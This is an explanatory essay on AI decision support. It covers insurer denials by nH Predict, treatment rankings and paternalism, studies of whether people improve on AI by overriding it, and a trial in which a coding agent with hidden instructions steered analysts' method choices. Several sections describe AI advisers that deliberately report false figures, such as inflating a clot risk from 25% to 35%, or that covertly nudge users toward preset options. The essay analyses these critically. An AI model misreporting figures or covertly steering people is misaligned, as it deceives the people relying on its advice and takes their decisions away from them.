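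The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of these denials were reversed when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients did so. The 90% figure covers only appealed denials, though people often quote it as the tool's error rate. If 10,000 patients were denied care, these figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the other 9,980 denials may have been right much more often. But when so few patients appeal, an insurer saves money on nearly all its wrong denials and has little financial reason to look for them.

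The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase suggests that the company's practice changed, but it doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong or how much the tool contributed.

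UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court has left that question for later. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies every allegation that it doesn't expressly accept. The surviving claims are also narrower than the public argument. They depend on whether the company broke a promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A court could therefore rule for either side without deciding whether the tool had the right goal.

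The March order may still reveal what the goal was. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's development goals, the savings the company expected on this kind of care, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations. The company can withhold the source code, but the code might estimate recovery time without bias and contain nothing about money. The savings targets and staff incentives would be better evidence of what the company wanted people to do with the estimate.

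A trial is at least a year away. In its May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients as a class, and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. A *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and required the parties to propose new dates for other steps, so the May dates may have changed.

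An insurer has to limit costs, and money it spends on unnecessary care isn't available for other patients. But a patient who hears that the recommended stay is 19 days will probably take this as a judgement about his recovery. If the number also reflects the insurer's costs, he needs to know that to decide whether to accept it.

### Treatment rankings and paternalism

Even a hospital that cares only about its patients' health has to decide how to compare a longer life with a more comfortable one. In *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), the ethicist Rosalind McDougall discussed Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked cancer treatments. Any ranking of treatments depends on a judgement about what makes one outcome better than another. McDougall argued that if this judgement is fixed and hidden in the program, the patient doesn't get to make it. Medicine had moved away from the idea that the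 doctor knows best, towards decisions that doctors and patients make together, and such a program could bring the old paternalism back.

In a made-up example, treatment A gives a patient 24 months to live, with severe side effects, and treatment B gives her 18 months with mild ones. A program that ranks treatments by survival time puts A first. If the patient thinks a month on A is worth 0.6 of a healthy month, and a month on B is worth 0.9, then A is worth 24 × 0.6 = 14.4 healthy months and B is worth 18 × 0.9 = 16.2, so B is the better choice for her. A would come first only if she valued a month on it at more than 0.675 of a healthy month.

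The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had blurred the difference between giving advice and making the decision. The patient can still turn down treatment A, but that doesn't help her much if she thinks "ranked first" means "medically best" and doesn't know that the program counted only months of survival. Doctors can also have hidden values, but a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, which is harder if every hospital uses the same program.

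McDougall proposed making these programs "value-flexible" rather than getting rid of them. They would collect patients' goals and rank the treatments accordingly. This answers most of the objection, provided the program can identify what patients want. That may be difficult, because few people can say offhand whether a month of nausea is worth 0.6 or 0.7 of a healthy month.

Patients often don't need to put an exact number on their preferences. A program can calculate the point at which its advice would change, and the patient only has to say which side of it she is on. If the probability of a clot is 25%, for example, treatment is better when the harm of treating needlessly is less than one third of the benefit of treating a clot, because 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. If she is sure the harm is much less or much more than that, the program can recommend an option. If she can't tell, the two options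 are probably about equally good for her, and a wrong guess would do her little harm.

An unconscious patient can't answer questions, so someone has to predict what she would want. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own writing and other personal data to make this prediction. Relatives are the obvious comparison, and a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that they predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only about 68% of the time.

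A high score for a language model could be misleading. If 80% of patients want a certain treatment, a model that always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time and wrong about every patient who would refuse. A useful test would report the model's accuracy separately for the patients who would refuse, since a standard recommendation is wrong for them. When a patient is awake, a prediction is at best a starting point for asking her what she wants.

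### When the best plan is the wrong advice

Even if the program has exactly the right goal, the best plan may be bad advice when people follow only part of it. For example, doctors might usually prescribe an old drug whose result is worth 8 points. A new drug is worth 10 points if the doctor orders a blood test a week later and adjusts the dose, but only 2 points if she forgets. The best plan is the new drug with the test, but a doctor who prescribes the new drug and forgets the test would have done better with the old one.

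Now suppose doctors follow each step of the program's advice half the time and otherwise do what they are used to, which doesn't include the test. Of 100 patients, 50 get the old drug, 25 get the new drug with the test, and 25 get the new drug without it. The average result is 7 points, which is worse than if the program had recommended nothing.

| How often doctors follow each step | Average result if the program recommends the new drug and the test | Average result if it recommends the old drug |
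|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.00 | 8.00 |
| 75% | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 90% | 9.08 | 8.00 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 8.00 |

The program should therefore recommend the old drug unless doctors follow its advice more than 75% of the time.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet developed a general method for problems of this kind. They write θ for the share of the time that a person follows the advice, and model what the person actually does as

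θ × recommended plan + (1 − θ) × usual practice.

The program then looks for the recommendation that optimizes this mixture. They proved that a program that ignores θ and recommends the ideal plan can do arbitrarily worse than usual practice.

The losses in the simulations were smaller. In a problem about when to repair a machine, recommending the ideal plan achieved up to 13.34% less value than the best recommendation. In a simplified medical problem with three possible doses, the loss reached 6.52% if doctors usually gave the low dose, but stayed below 1% if they usually gave the medium or high one. The method therefore depends on knowing what people do without advice as well as how often they follow it.

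This problem arises when one step is good only if someone also takes the next. It doesn't arise when decisions are separate. If treating the woman with the suspected clot has no effect on later choices, the program should recommend the same thing whether doctors follow its advice 50% or 100% of the time.

Some evidence from real workplaces suggests that adjusting advice can help. Alibaba changed its box recommendations for orders where workers seemed likely to overrule the software. Workers then departed from the advice 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

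It is less clear that such adjustments are honest. A program that recommends the old drug because it predicts that doctors will forget the blood test may give the most useful advice, but a doctor will probably take it to mean that the old drug is better. The program could avoid misleading her by advising her to use the new drug if she will order the test and the old one otherwise. This would sometimes produce worse results, because people overestimate how reliably they will follow a plan, but it would let her correct the prediction if she would in fact remember the test.

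Adjusting a number is harder to defend. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies an adviser who wants to move someone's final estimate to a target. For example, a manager thinks a repair will take 10 days, and the adviser knows it will take 20. If the manager gives both opinions equal weight, the adviser can bring the manager to the correct estimate by saying 30, which the adviser knows is false. If the manager also asks a chatbot that says 14, and weights all three opinions equally, the adviser has to say 36 to get the same result.

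In an experiment with 69 people who forecast figures for a city, Liu and Sinchaisri found that adjusting the advice to offset a chatbot's error made the final forecasts more accurate on average than unadjusted advice did. But their model assumes that people don't work out what the adviser is doing. A manager who found out would stop taking the adviser's numbers at face value, including the unadjusted ones.

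The same technique works for any target, including one that serves the adviser's organisation. The woman who fears bleeding wants treatment only if her chance of a clot is above 33%. If her chance is 25%, a program that predicted she would refuse could report it as 35%, and she would agree to the drug. If she has no clot, she may never learn that the program replaced her view of the risk with the hospital's.

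## Whether people improve results by overriding AI

Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer can override it. She corrects 40 of its 100 errors but also overturns 60 of its right answers. That leaves 880 right decisions, so her overrides lower accuracy from 90% to 88%.

Write a for the AI's accuracy, c for the share of its errors that she corrects, and s for the share of its right answers that she overturns. Her overrides raise accuracy only if

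(1 − a) × c > a × s

which means that she must correct more errors than she introduces. This gets harder as the AI improves, because it leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The table shows what share of the right answers she can overturn before she starts to do harm.

| AI's accuracy | Limit if she catches every error | Limit if she catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
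| 80% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

An AI that is 99% accurate makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects all 10 still makes the results worse if she overturns 11 of the 990 right answers.

A reviewer who corrects errors and overturns right answers at constant rates can improve one AI's results and worsen another's. If the AI in the first example had been right in only 800 cases, the same reviewer would have corrected 80 errors and overturned about 53 right answers.

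This count gives all errors equal weight, though some are often worse than others. For the woman with the suspected lung clot, treatment gains 4 points if she has a clot and loses 1 point if she doesn't. Overriding "wait" therefore improves the result on average if the doctor is right more than one time in five, while overriding "treat" does so only if the doctor is right more than four times in five. Most studies of overriding report plain accuracy, so they can miss the benefit of a reviewer who makes many small mistakes to prevent a few terrible ones.

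### Averages across many experiments

To find out whether overriding helps, researchers have to compare a person working with AI against the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

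They measured each difference with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with a g of −0.23.

That average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

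In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which the review includes, participants used an AI that was right 73% of the time, first to spot fake hotel reviews and then to identify birds.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI made errors at the same rate in both tasks, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding who is right when the AI disagrees with her. This is plausible, but their review didn't test it directly.

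The losses occurred in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive, though the 34 results were too few to rule out chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference overall.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong, but the pattern is close to the one they had found by hand in an almost entirely different set of studies.

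The second figure is based on 171 results, because fewer than one in ten included a test of the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but without an AI-only score they can't show whether people improve on the AI. Both reviews also compare the combination with the higher of the human-only and AI-only scores. Because those scores are noisy, picking the higher one makes the comparison a little too demanding.

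Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the argument for dividing decisions between them, but the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### Radiologists who had more information than the AI

Many of these experiments used online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. Experts might do better, especially if they know things that the AI doesn't. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They saw some X-rays alone, some with disease probabilities that an AI had estimated from only the X-ray, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both.

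Most of these chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities didn't improve the radiologists' judgements on average, but seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own estimates closer to them, shrinking the gap by 18%. They did better when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when it gave a middling one. For example, a radiologist assessing a healthy patient might raise her estimate of the chance of disease from 5% to 20% after seeing an AI estimate of 40%. Across all cases, the gains and losses cancelled out.

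Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion and double-counted what both had seen in the X-ray. Given one patient with a condition and one without, the AI would give the sick patient the higher probability 85% of the time. Combining its estimate with the radiologist's in the best possible way would raise this to 88%, so the radiologists had useful information but couldn't reliably add it. The researchers calculate that a hospital would do best to give most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's answer.

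The AI gave probabilities and didn't recommend a decision, so this isn't quite a study of overriding. The study also dates from 2019, and a modern system could probably use the clinical history too, which would remove much of what the radiologists could add.

### Judges in two American courts

Bail judges also know things that the software doesn't, but unlike the radiologists, they receive a recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where a tool recommends releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges often override it in both directions.

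A judge might override the tool because she is more lenient than its designers or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To measure only the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 the tool rated safest. To handle the missing outcomes of detained defendants, they relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, much as the New York bail study had.

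On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They had about as much experience as their colleagues, so a court couldn't find them by selecting for long service. Their politics and release rates were also similar, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

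Judges in this city can't easily defend their overrides by citing goals the tool left out, such as protecting a defendant's job, because the law requires them to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges better at overriding algorithmic advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

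A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which a judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses the defendant's age and criminal history. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions.

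The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. It would have imposed cash bail more often than the judge did on people who would have committed no crime if released, without clearly preventing more crime. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge, though it is much less capable than current models.

The judge was clearly better than the tool if a needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better. The tool was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases.

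The two court studies conflict less than they seem to. In Wisconsin, the researchers evaluated the tool's recommendations as they stood, including its cut-off for cash bail. Suppose a tool ranks 100 defendants perfectly by risk and recommends bail for the riskiest 50, but only 25 would commit a crime. It makes 25 errors, all of them recommendations of bail for people who would not commit a crime. A judge who sets bail for 25 people and is right about 15 of them makes 20 errors, because she sets bail for ten people who would not commit a crime and misses ten who would. She makes fewer errors than the tool despite ranking defendants much less accurately, but the tool would make none if its cut-off were moved to the riskiest 25.

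The Wisconsin trial therefore gives a good reason not to let that tool decide with that cut-off. It is weaker evidence that the judge was better than the tool at telling who was dangerous, the skill the other study measured. The Wisconsin judge might also have been among the skilled 10%.

### Clinicians who kept their wrong answers

In the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians using AI did better than the AI alone only where most of their overrides were right. In each study, clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they kept an answer that differed from the AI's.

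| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

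In the spine study, clinicians also sometimes dropped an answer that they and the AI had both given. Campagner and colleagues show that the combination then beats the AI alone if

right overrides − wrong overrides > right shared answers dropped − wrong shared answers dropped.

The spine clinicians overrode the AI correctly 45 times and wrongly 9 times, a net gain of 36. They also dropped 16 right answers and 10 wrong ones that they had shared with the AI, a net loss of 6, which left an overall gain of 30.

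The problem in the four failures seems to have been that clinicians rejected most of the AI's corrections, though they resisted its mistakes fairly well. Across the four studies, Campagner and colleagues counted 2,016 cases in which the clinician started out wrong and the AI was right, and clinicians kept their wrong answer in 66% of them. In the 1,188 cases where the clinician started out right and the AI was wrong, clinicians kept their right answer 86% of the time. The researchers instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it.

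Answering before seeing the AI's answer may have contributed, since people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already committed to. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first might instead accept it when it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment by Dratsch in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions.

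### Checking an AI that is nearly always right

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also cites better evidence that a strong AI discourages checking, from a study by Dell'Acqua of recruiters assessing job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI read the applications less carefully, and performed worse, than those whose AI the researcher had deliberately weakened.

Putting less effort into checking may be a reasonable response to the work. If each case takes two minutes to check, a checker who never misses an error needs an average of 20 minutes to find one when the AI errs in one case in 10, and 200 minutes when it errs in one in 100. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the operations researcher Gérard Cachon argues that workers put in less effort because they can see that careful review will rarely find anything. A firm then has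 to pay more to keep them checking properly, and this cost rises as the AI improves.

A firm that pays for careful checking may not gain from it if its staff override too often. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers who often overrode test-based recommendations ended up with worse hires. In the formula, a bored reviewer has a low c and an overconfident one has a high s, and an incentive that fixes one problem may worsen the other. For example, if a company pays its reviewers for every error they report, they will probably overturn more right answers too.

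### Private information that people use well

The skilled bail judges did better than their colleagues because of how they used facts that weren't in the tool, not because they read the file better. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions from the recorded facts alone. If a judge's actual decisions are better than the predicted ones, then what she notices in court is helping her. This was true of the skilled judges, but most judges' actual decisions were worse than the predicted ones. Those judges would have made better decisions if they had applied their usual habits to the file and ignored everything else.

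The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, but misconduct did not detectably fall.

In a survey, the skilled judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The others put more weight on demographic facts such as race. This suggests that a court could improve its judges' overrides by telling them what to look for, but nobody has shown that this works. Judges may also need skill to recognise mental illness, which they won't gain just by knowing that it matters.

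A sister's remark about a head injury is an easier case because the doctor already knows why the injury matters, and doesn't have to learn from experience whether it predicts anything. A judge who thinks a defendant looks hostile has no such theory of why it matters, and may never find out whether her impression was useful.

### Learning from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians that tested whether feedback helps people find out when an AI is wrong. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

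The labels were worthless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect.

| | Drug works equally for all | Drug works for nobody |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "high" patients | 70 | 68 |
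| Rated effectiveness for "low" patients | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels in both experiments and rated the drug more effective for the "high" patients. In the first experiment, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "low" patients untreated, compared with 3 of the "high" ones. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, the false label led to about five fewer recoveries in the "low" group.

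The physicians' own decisions limited what they could see, so they did not necessarily ignore the evidence in front of them. To find out whether a drug works for "high" patients, a physician has to compare treated patients with untreated ones. The average physician had only three untreated "high" patients to compare with in the first experiment, and six or seven in the second. Someone who follows an AI closely sees many cases in which its advice seemed to work and very few that show what would have happened otherwise.

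The experiments show that doctors can keep following a useless classification even after seeing a series of outcomes. But physicians who want their patients to recover have a good reason not to experiment on them. Nobody had told these physicians how reliable the AI was, so they may also have assumed that someone had tested it, as they would for most hospital systems. The participants described themselves as doctors on an online platform. No group saw patients without labels, so the experiments can't show how well physicians would have judged the drug without AI.

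Feedback seems to work better in some other settings. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. Combining people and AI worked somewhat better in the experiments that gave such feedback, though this finding is tentative.

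The effect of explanations also depended on feedback. A person and an AI together tended to do better than either alone when participants received both explanations and feedback, but tended to do worse than the better of the two when participants received explanations without feedback. An explanation can make an answer more convincing even when the answer is wrong, and people need to see some results before they can tell which explanations to believe. This may be why explanations made no difference on average in the original review. But the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways too, and only a trial that gives feedback to some participants and not others can show whether feedback made the difference.

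### Faults that people can notice

People sometimes catch an AI's errors without any feedback. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline where a tool scores the risk to each child and staff decide which reports to investigate. A glitch made the tool show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow its recommendations in those cases.

The staff probably had information that the physicians lacked. Someone who takes a call hears what the caller alleges, and can notice that a low score doesn't fit a report of serious injuries. The physicians had only a label for each imaginary patient. A glitch may also produce scores that clearly don't fit the facts, whereas the errors of a working tool tend to look reasonable, so people who catch the first kind of error may still miss the second. To know whether the staff's overrides improved decisions overall, we would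 also need to know how often they rejected correct scores.

A simple warning can help people reject more of an AI's errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples of dark and light cells with advice from an AI. In the first phase, people who were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made errors on 13% of the samples where its advice was wrong. The error rate on those samples was 20% among people who were told that the AI was right 80% of the time, and 29% among people who were told nothing.

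The first two groups had received the same fact in different words. With the warning, people caught more errors and didn't appear to spoil more right answers, which is the combination the formula requires. But the task was to see which colour was more common, so anyone who looked could check the AI's answer. A warning is much less useful to a doctor who can't see whether the AI is right.

Showing contrary evidence on the screen may not be enough either. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged whether patients were heading for an emergency. Accurate AI predictions improved their judgements by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, their performance got worse by more than 100%, even when the display also highlighted patient data that didn't support its prediction. The prediction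 appeared as a solid red bar, and the researchers think it drew attention away from everything else. A less prominent bar might have made errors easier to catch, but it might also have made accurate predictions less helpful.

### Deciding who may override

Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overriding will suit everyone, since only a few judges override well. A court could let those judges depart from the tool and hold the others to the tool's advice. A hospital could do the same with its doctors, but would first have to find out which ones override well.

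It takes many cases to tell whether a doctor's overrides are better than chance. Suppose a doctor has overridden a program 20 times and was right 12 times. A doctor whose overrides were no better than coin flips would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. With 120 right out of 200, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, since a coin would do that well only about 3 times in 1,000. But a doctor who overrides the program once a week would need almost four years to reach 200 cases, and by then the hospital will probably have replaced the program.

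The hospital could get an answer sooner if it kept a single copy of Paul Meehl's record of exceptions for all its doctors and asked them to give a reason for each override. It might find, for example, that overrides citing a recent head injury are nearly always right, while those citing a general impression are right 40% of the time. It could then let any doctor override because of a recent head injury, but ask for a second opinion before anyone acts on a general impression. A head injury will also remain a good reason to override a new program, unless that program already takes it into account.

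## Whether people still make up their own minds

A doctor who overrides a program's recommendation has clearly formed her own view, but when she accepts it, the prescription doesn't show whether she thought the case through or simply signed. This needn't matter to people who care only about accuracy, but many think that patients and professionals should make up their own minds, even if this leads to some mistakes, and they call this autonomy. The word covers three different things, and a person can lose one and keep another.

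### Three kinds of autonomy

A person has the final say if nothing happens without her agreement. She reasons for herself if she reaches her view by weighing the considerations, and doesn't just adopt someone else's conclusion. She chooses by her own values if the choice fits what she cares about, such as how much she dreads bleeding. Here is how the three can come apart for the woman with the suspected lung clot:

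| Situation | Final say | Own reasoning | Own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hears the risks, weighs them and refuses the drug | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A program asks how much she fears bleeding, and she accepts its advice without further thought | Yes | No | Yes |
| She compares the risks carefully, but takes the hospital's 4-to-1 ratio for a medical fact | Yes | Yes | No |
| She agrees to whatever the hospital recommends | Yes | No | Only by luck |
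| She is unconscious, and her sister tells the doctor what she would want | No | No | Yes |

A hospital can protect a patient's final say by requiring her consent before she gets a drug, and it can check for her signature. No such rule ensures that her reasons and priorities are her own, because that depends on how she reached her answer. Defenders of human control usually ask for the final say, but a patient can keep it even when a program has persuaded her by supplying both her reasons and her priorities.

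### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), experts who hand work to an AI agent usually assume that the agent writes the code while they still make the important choices, such as what to measure and how to read unclear evidence. In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* tested this assumption in a randomised trial of 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to work out what causes what.

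Each participant played the chief analyst of a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. The board would keep the service only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, then submitted an estimate and recommended either extending the service to every farm or ending it.

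On the way they had to make four choices of method, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out along with the final recommendation:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison between farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
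| Farms to cover | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but the choice may determine the result. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% and costs by 4%. Yield per dollar then rises by only about 1%. An analyst who measures yield per hectare will recommend a rollout, while one who measures yield per dollar will recommend stopping.

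For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying anything, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that no participant suspected this.

On the four choices of method, the analysts ended up on the agent's side 86% of the time. Without any influence, the figure would have been about 50%. Suppose that the agent's leaning settled a share f of the choices, and that analysts matched it by coincidence in half of the rest. Then

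f + (1 − f) / 2 = 0.86

which gives f = 0.72. The researchers' direct estimate is the same: analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option if their agent favoured it.

Part of the reason is that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. But when the agent disagreed with a position that an analyst had already taken, the analyst still switched 60% of the time, 53 points more often than when it agreed. According to IT之家, analysts with more experience, education or self-rated expertise were not reliably less influenced, and neither were those who distrusted AI.

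The agent also had a randomly assigned leaning on the final recommendation, but here the leaning's direct effect was only 17 percentage points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). If the leaning had made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up in about 7% of such trials. The trial therefore doesn't establish that an agent can talk analysts into a policy, though with 50 participants it can't rule out a sizeable effect either.

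An agent that has already shaped an analyst's estimate may not need to argue about the policy. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the four leanings on method predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst may therefore have largely settled her decision before she compares her estimate with the board's threshold.

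### Influence without error

Both options in the trial were defensible and neither was known to be correct, so following the agent was neither over-reliance nor under-reliance, and the trial can't show that anyone decided badly. The agent may even have improved the analysts' work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and in 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. All 50 analysts in the trial had the agent, so the coin flips didn't determine who used AI, and the unaided group may have differed in other ways. The gap is still large, and a farming board might happily accept some hidden influence in exchange for fewer flaws and faster work.

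When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in their answers, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, which suggests they weren't fooling themselves. People asked to justify a method normally give reasons without saying where they first heard them. The analysts may have thought the agent's argument was good and adopted it, as students do with a textbook. But most would apparently have found the opposite argument just as good if the coin had landed the other way, and that should bother them. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose differently, and the analysts often didn't ask, so many of them reasoned from only one side's case.

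Long before AI, people credited their own judgement for decisions that outside information had swayed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as the students. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly denied it and said they had used their own judgement.

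AI differs in that it may push thousands of people towards the same choice. When the researchers gave the agent no side to argue for, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose a board hires three analysts, each equally likely to prefer either of two methods. Working alone, all three would agree a quarter of the time. If they all use the same agent and each sides with it 86% of the time, they would agree in about 64% of cases (0.86³ + 0.14³). The board would probably take their agreement as evidence that the method is sound, even though it mostly reflects the agent's preference.

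The strength of this influence in ordinary work is less certain. The agent had instructions to take a side, the analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third of them had no more than two years' experience in analysis. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

### Losing the habit of saying "I don't know"

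Reasoning for oneself includes noticing when one has no good basis for an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice affects this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

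In the last three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
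| Fourth | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth (AI answer appears unasked) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, people without AI were right on 27.5% of questions, and people with it were right on 9.2%. Some must therefore have dropped a correct answer for the model's wrong one, rather than only guessing where they would otherwise have stayed silent. The third experiment also measured confidence, which rose from an average of 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it.

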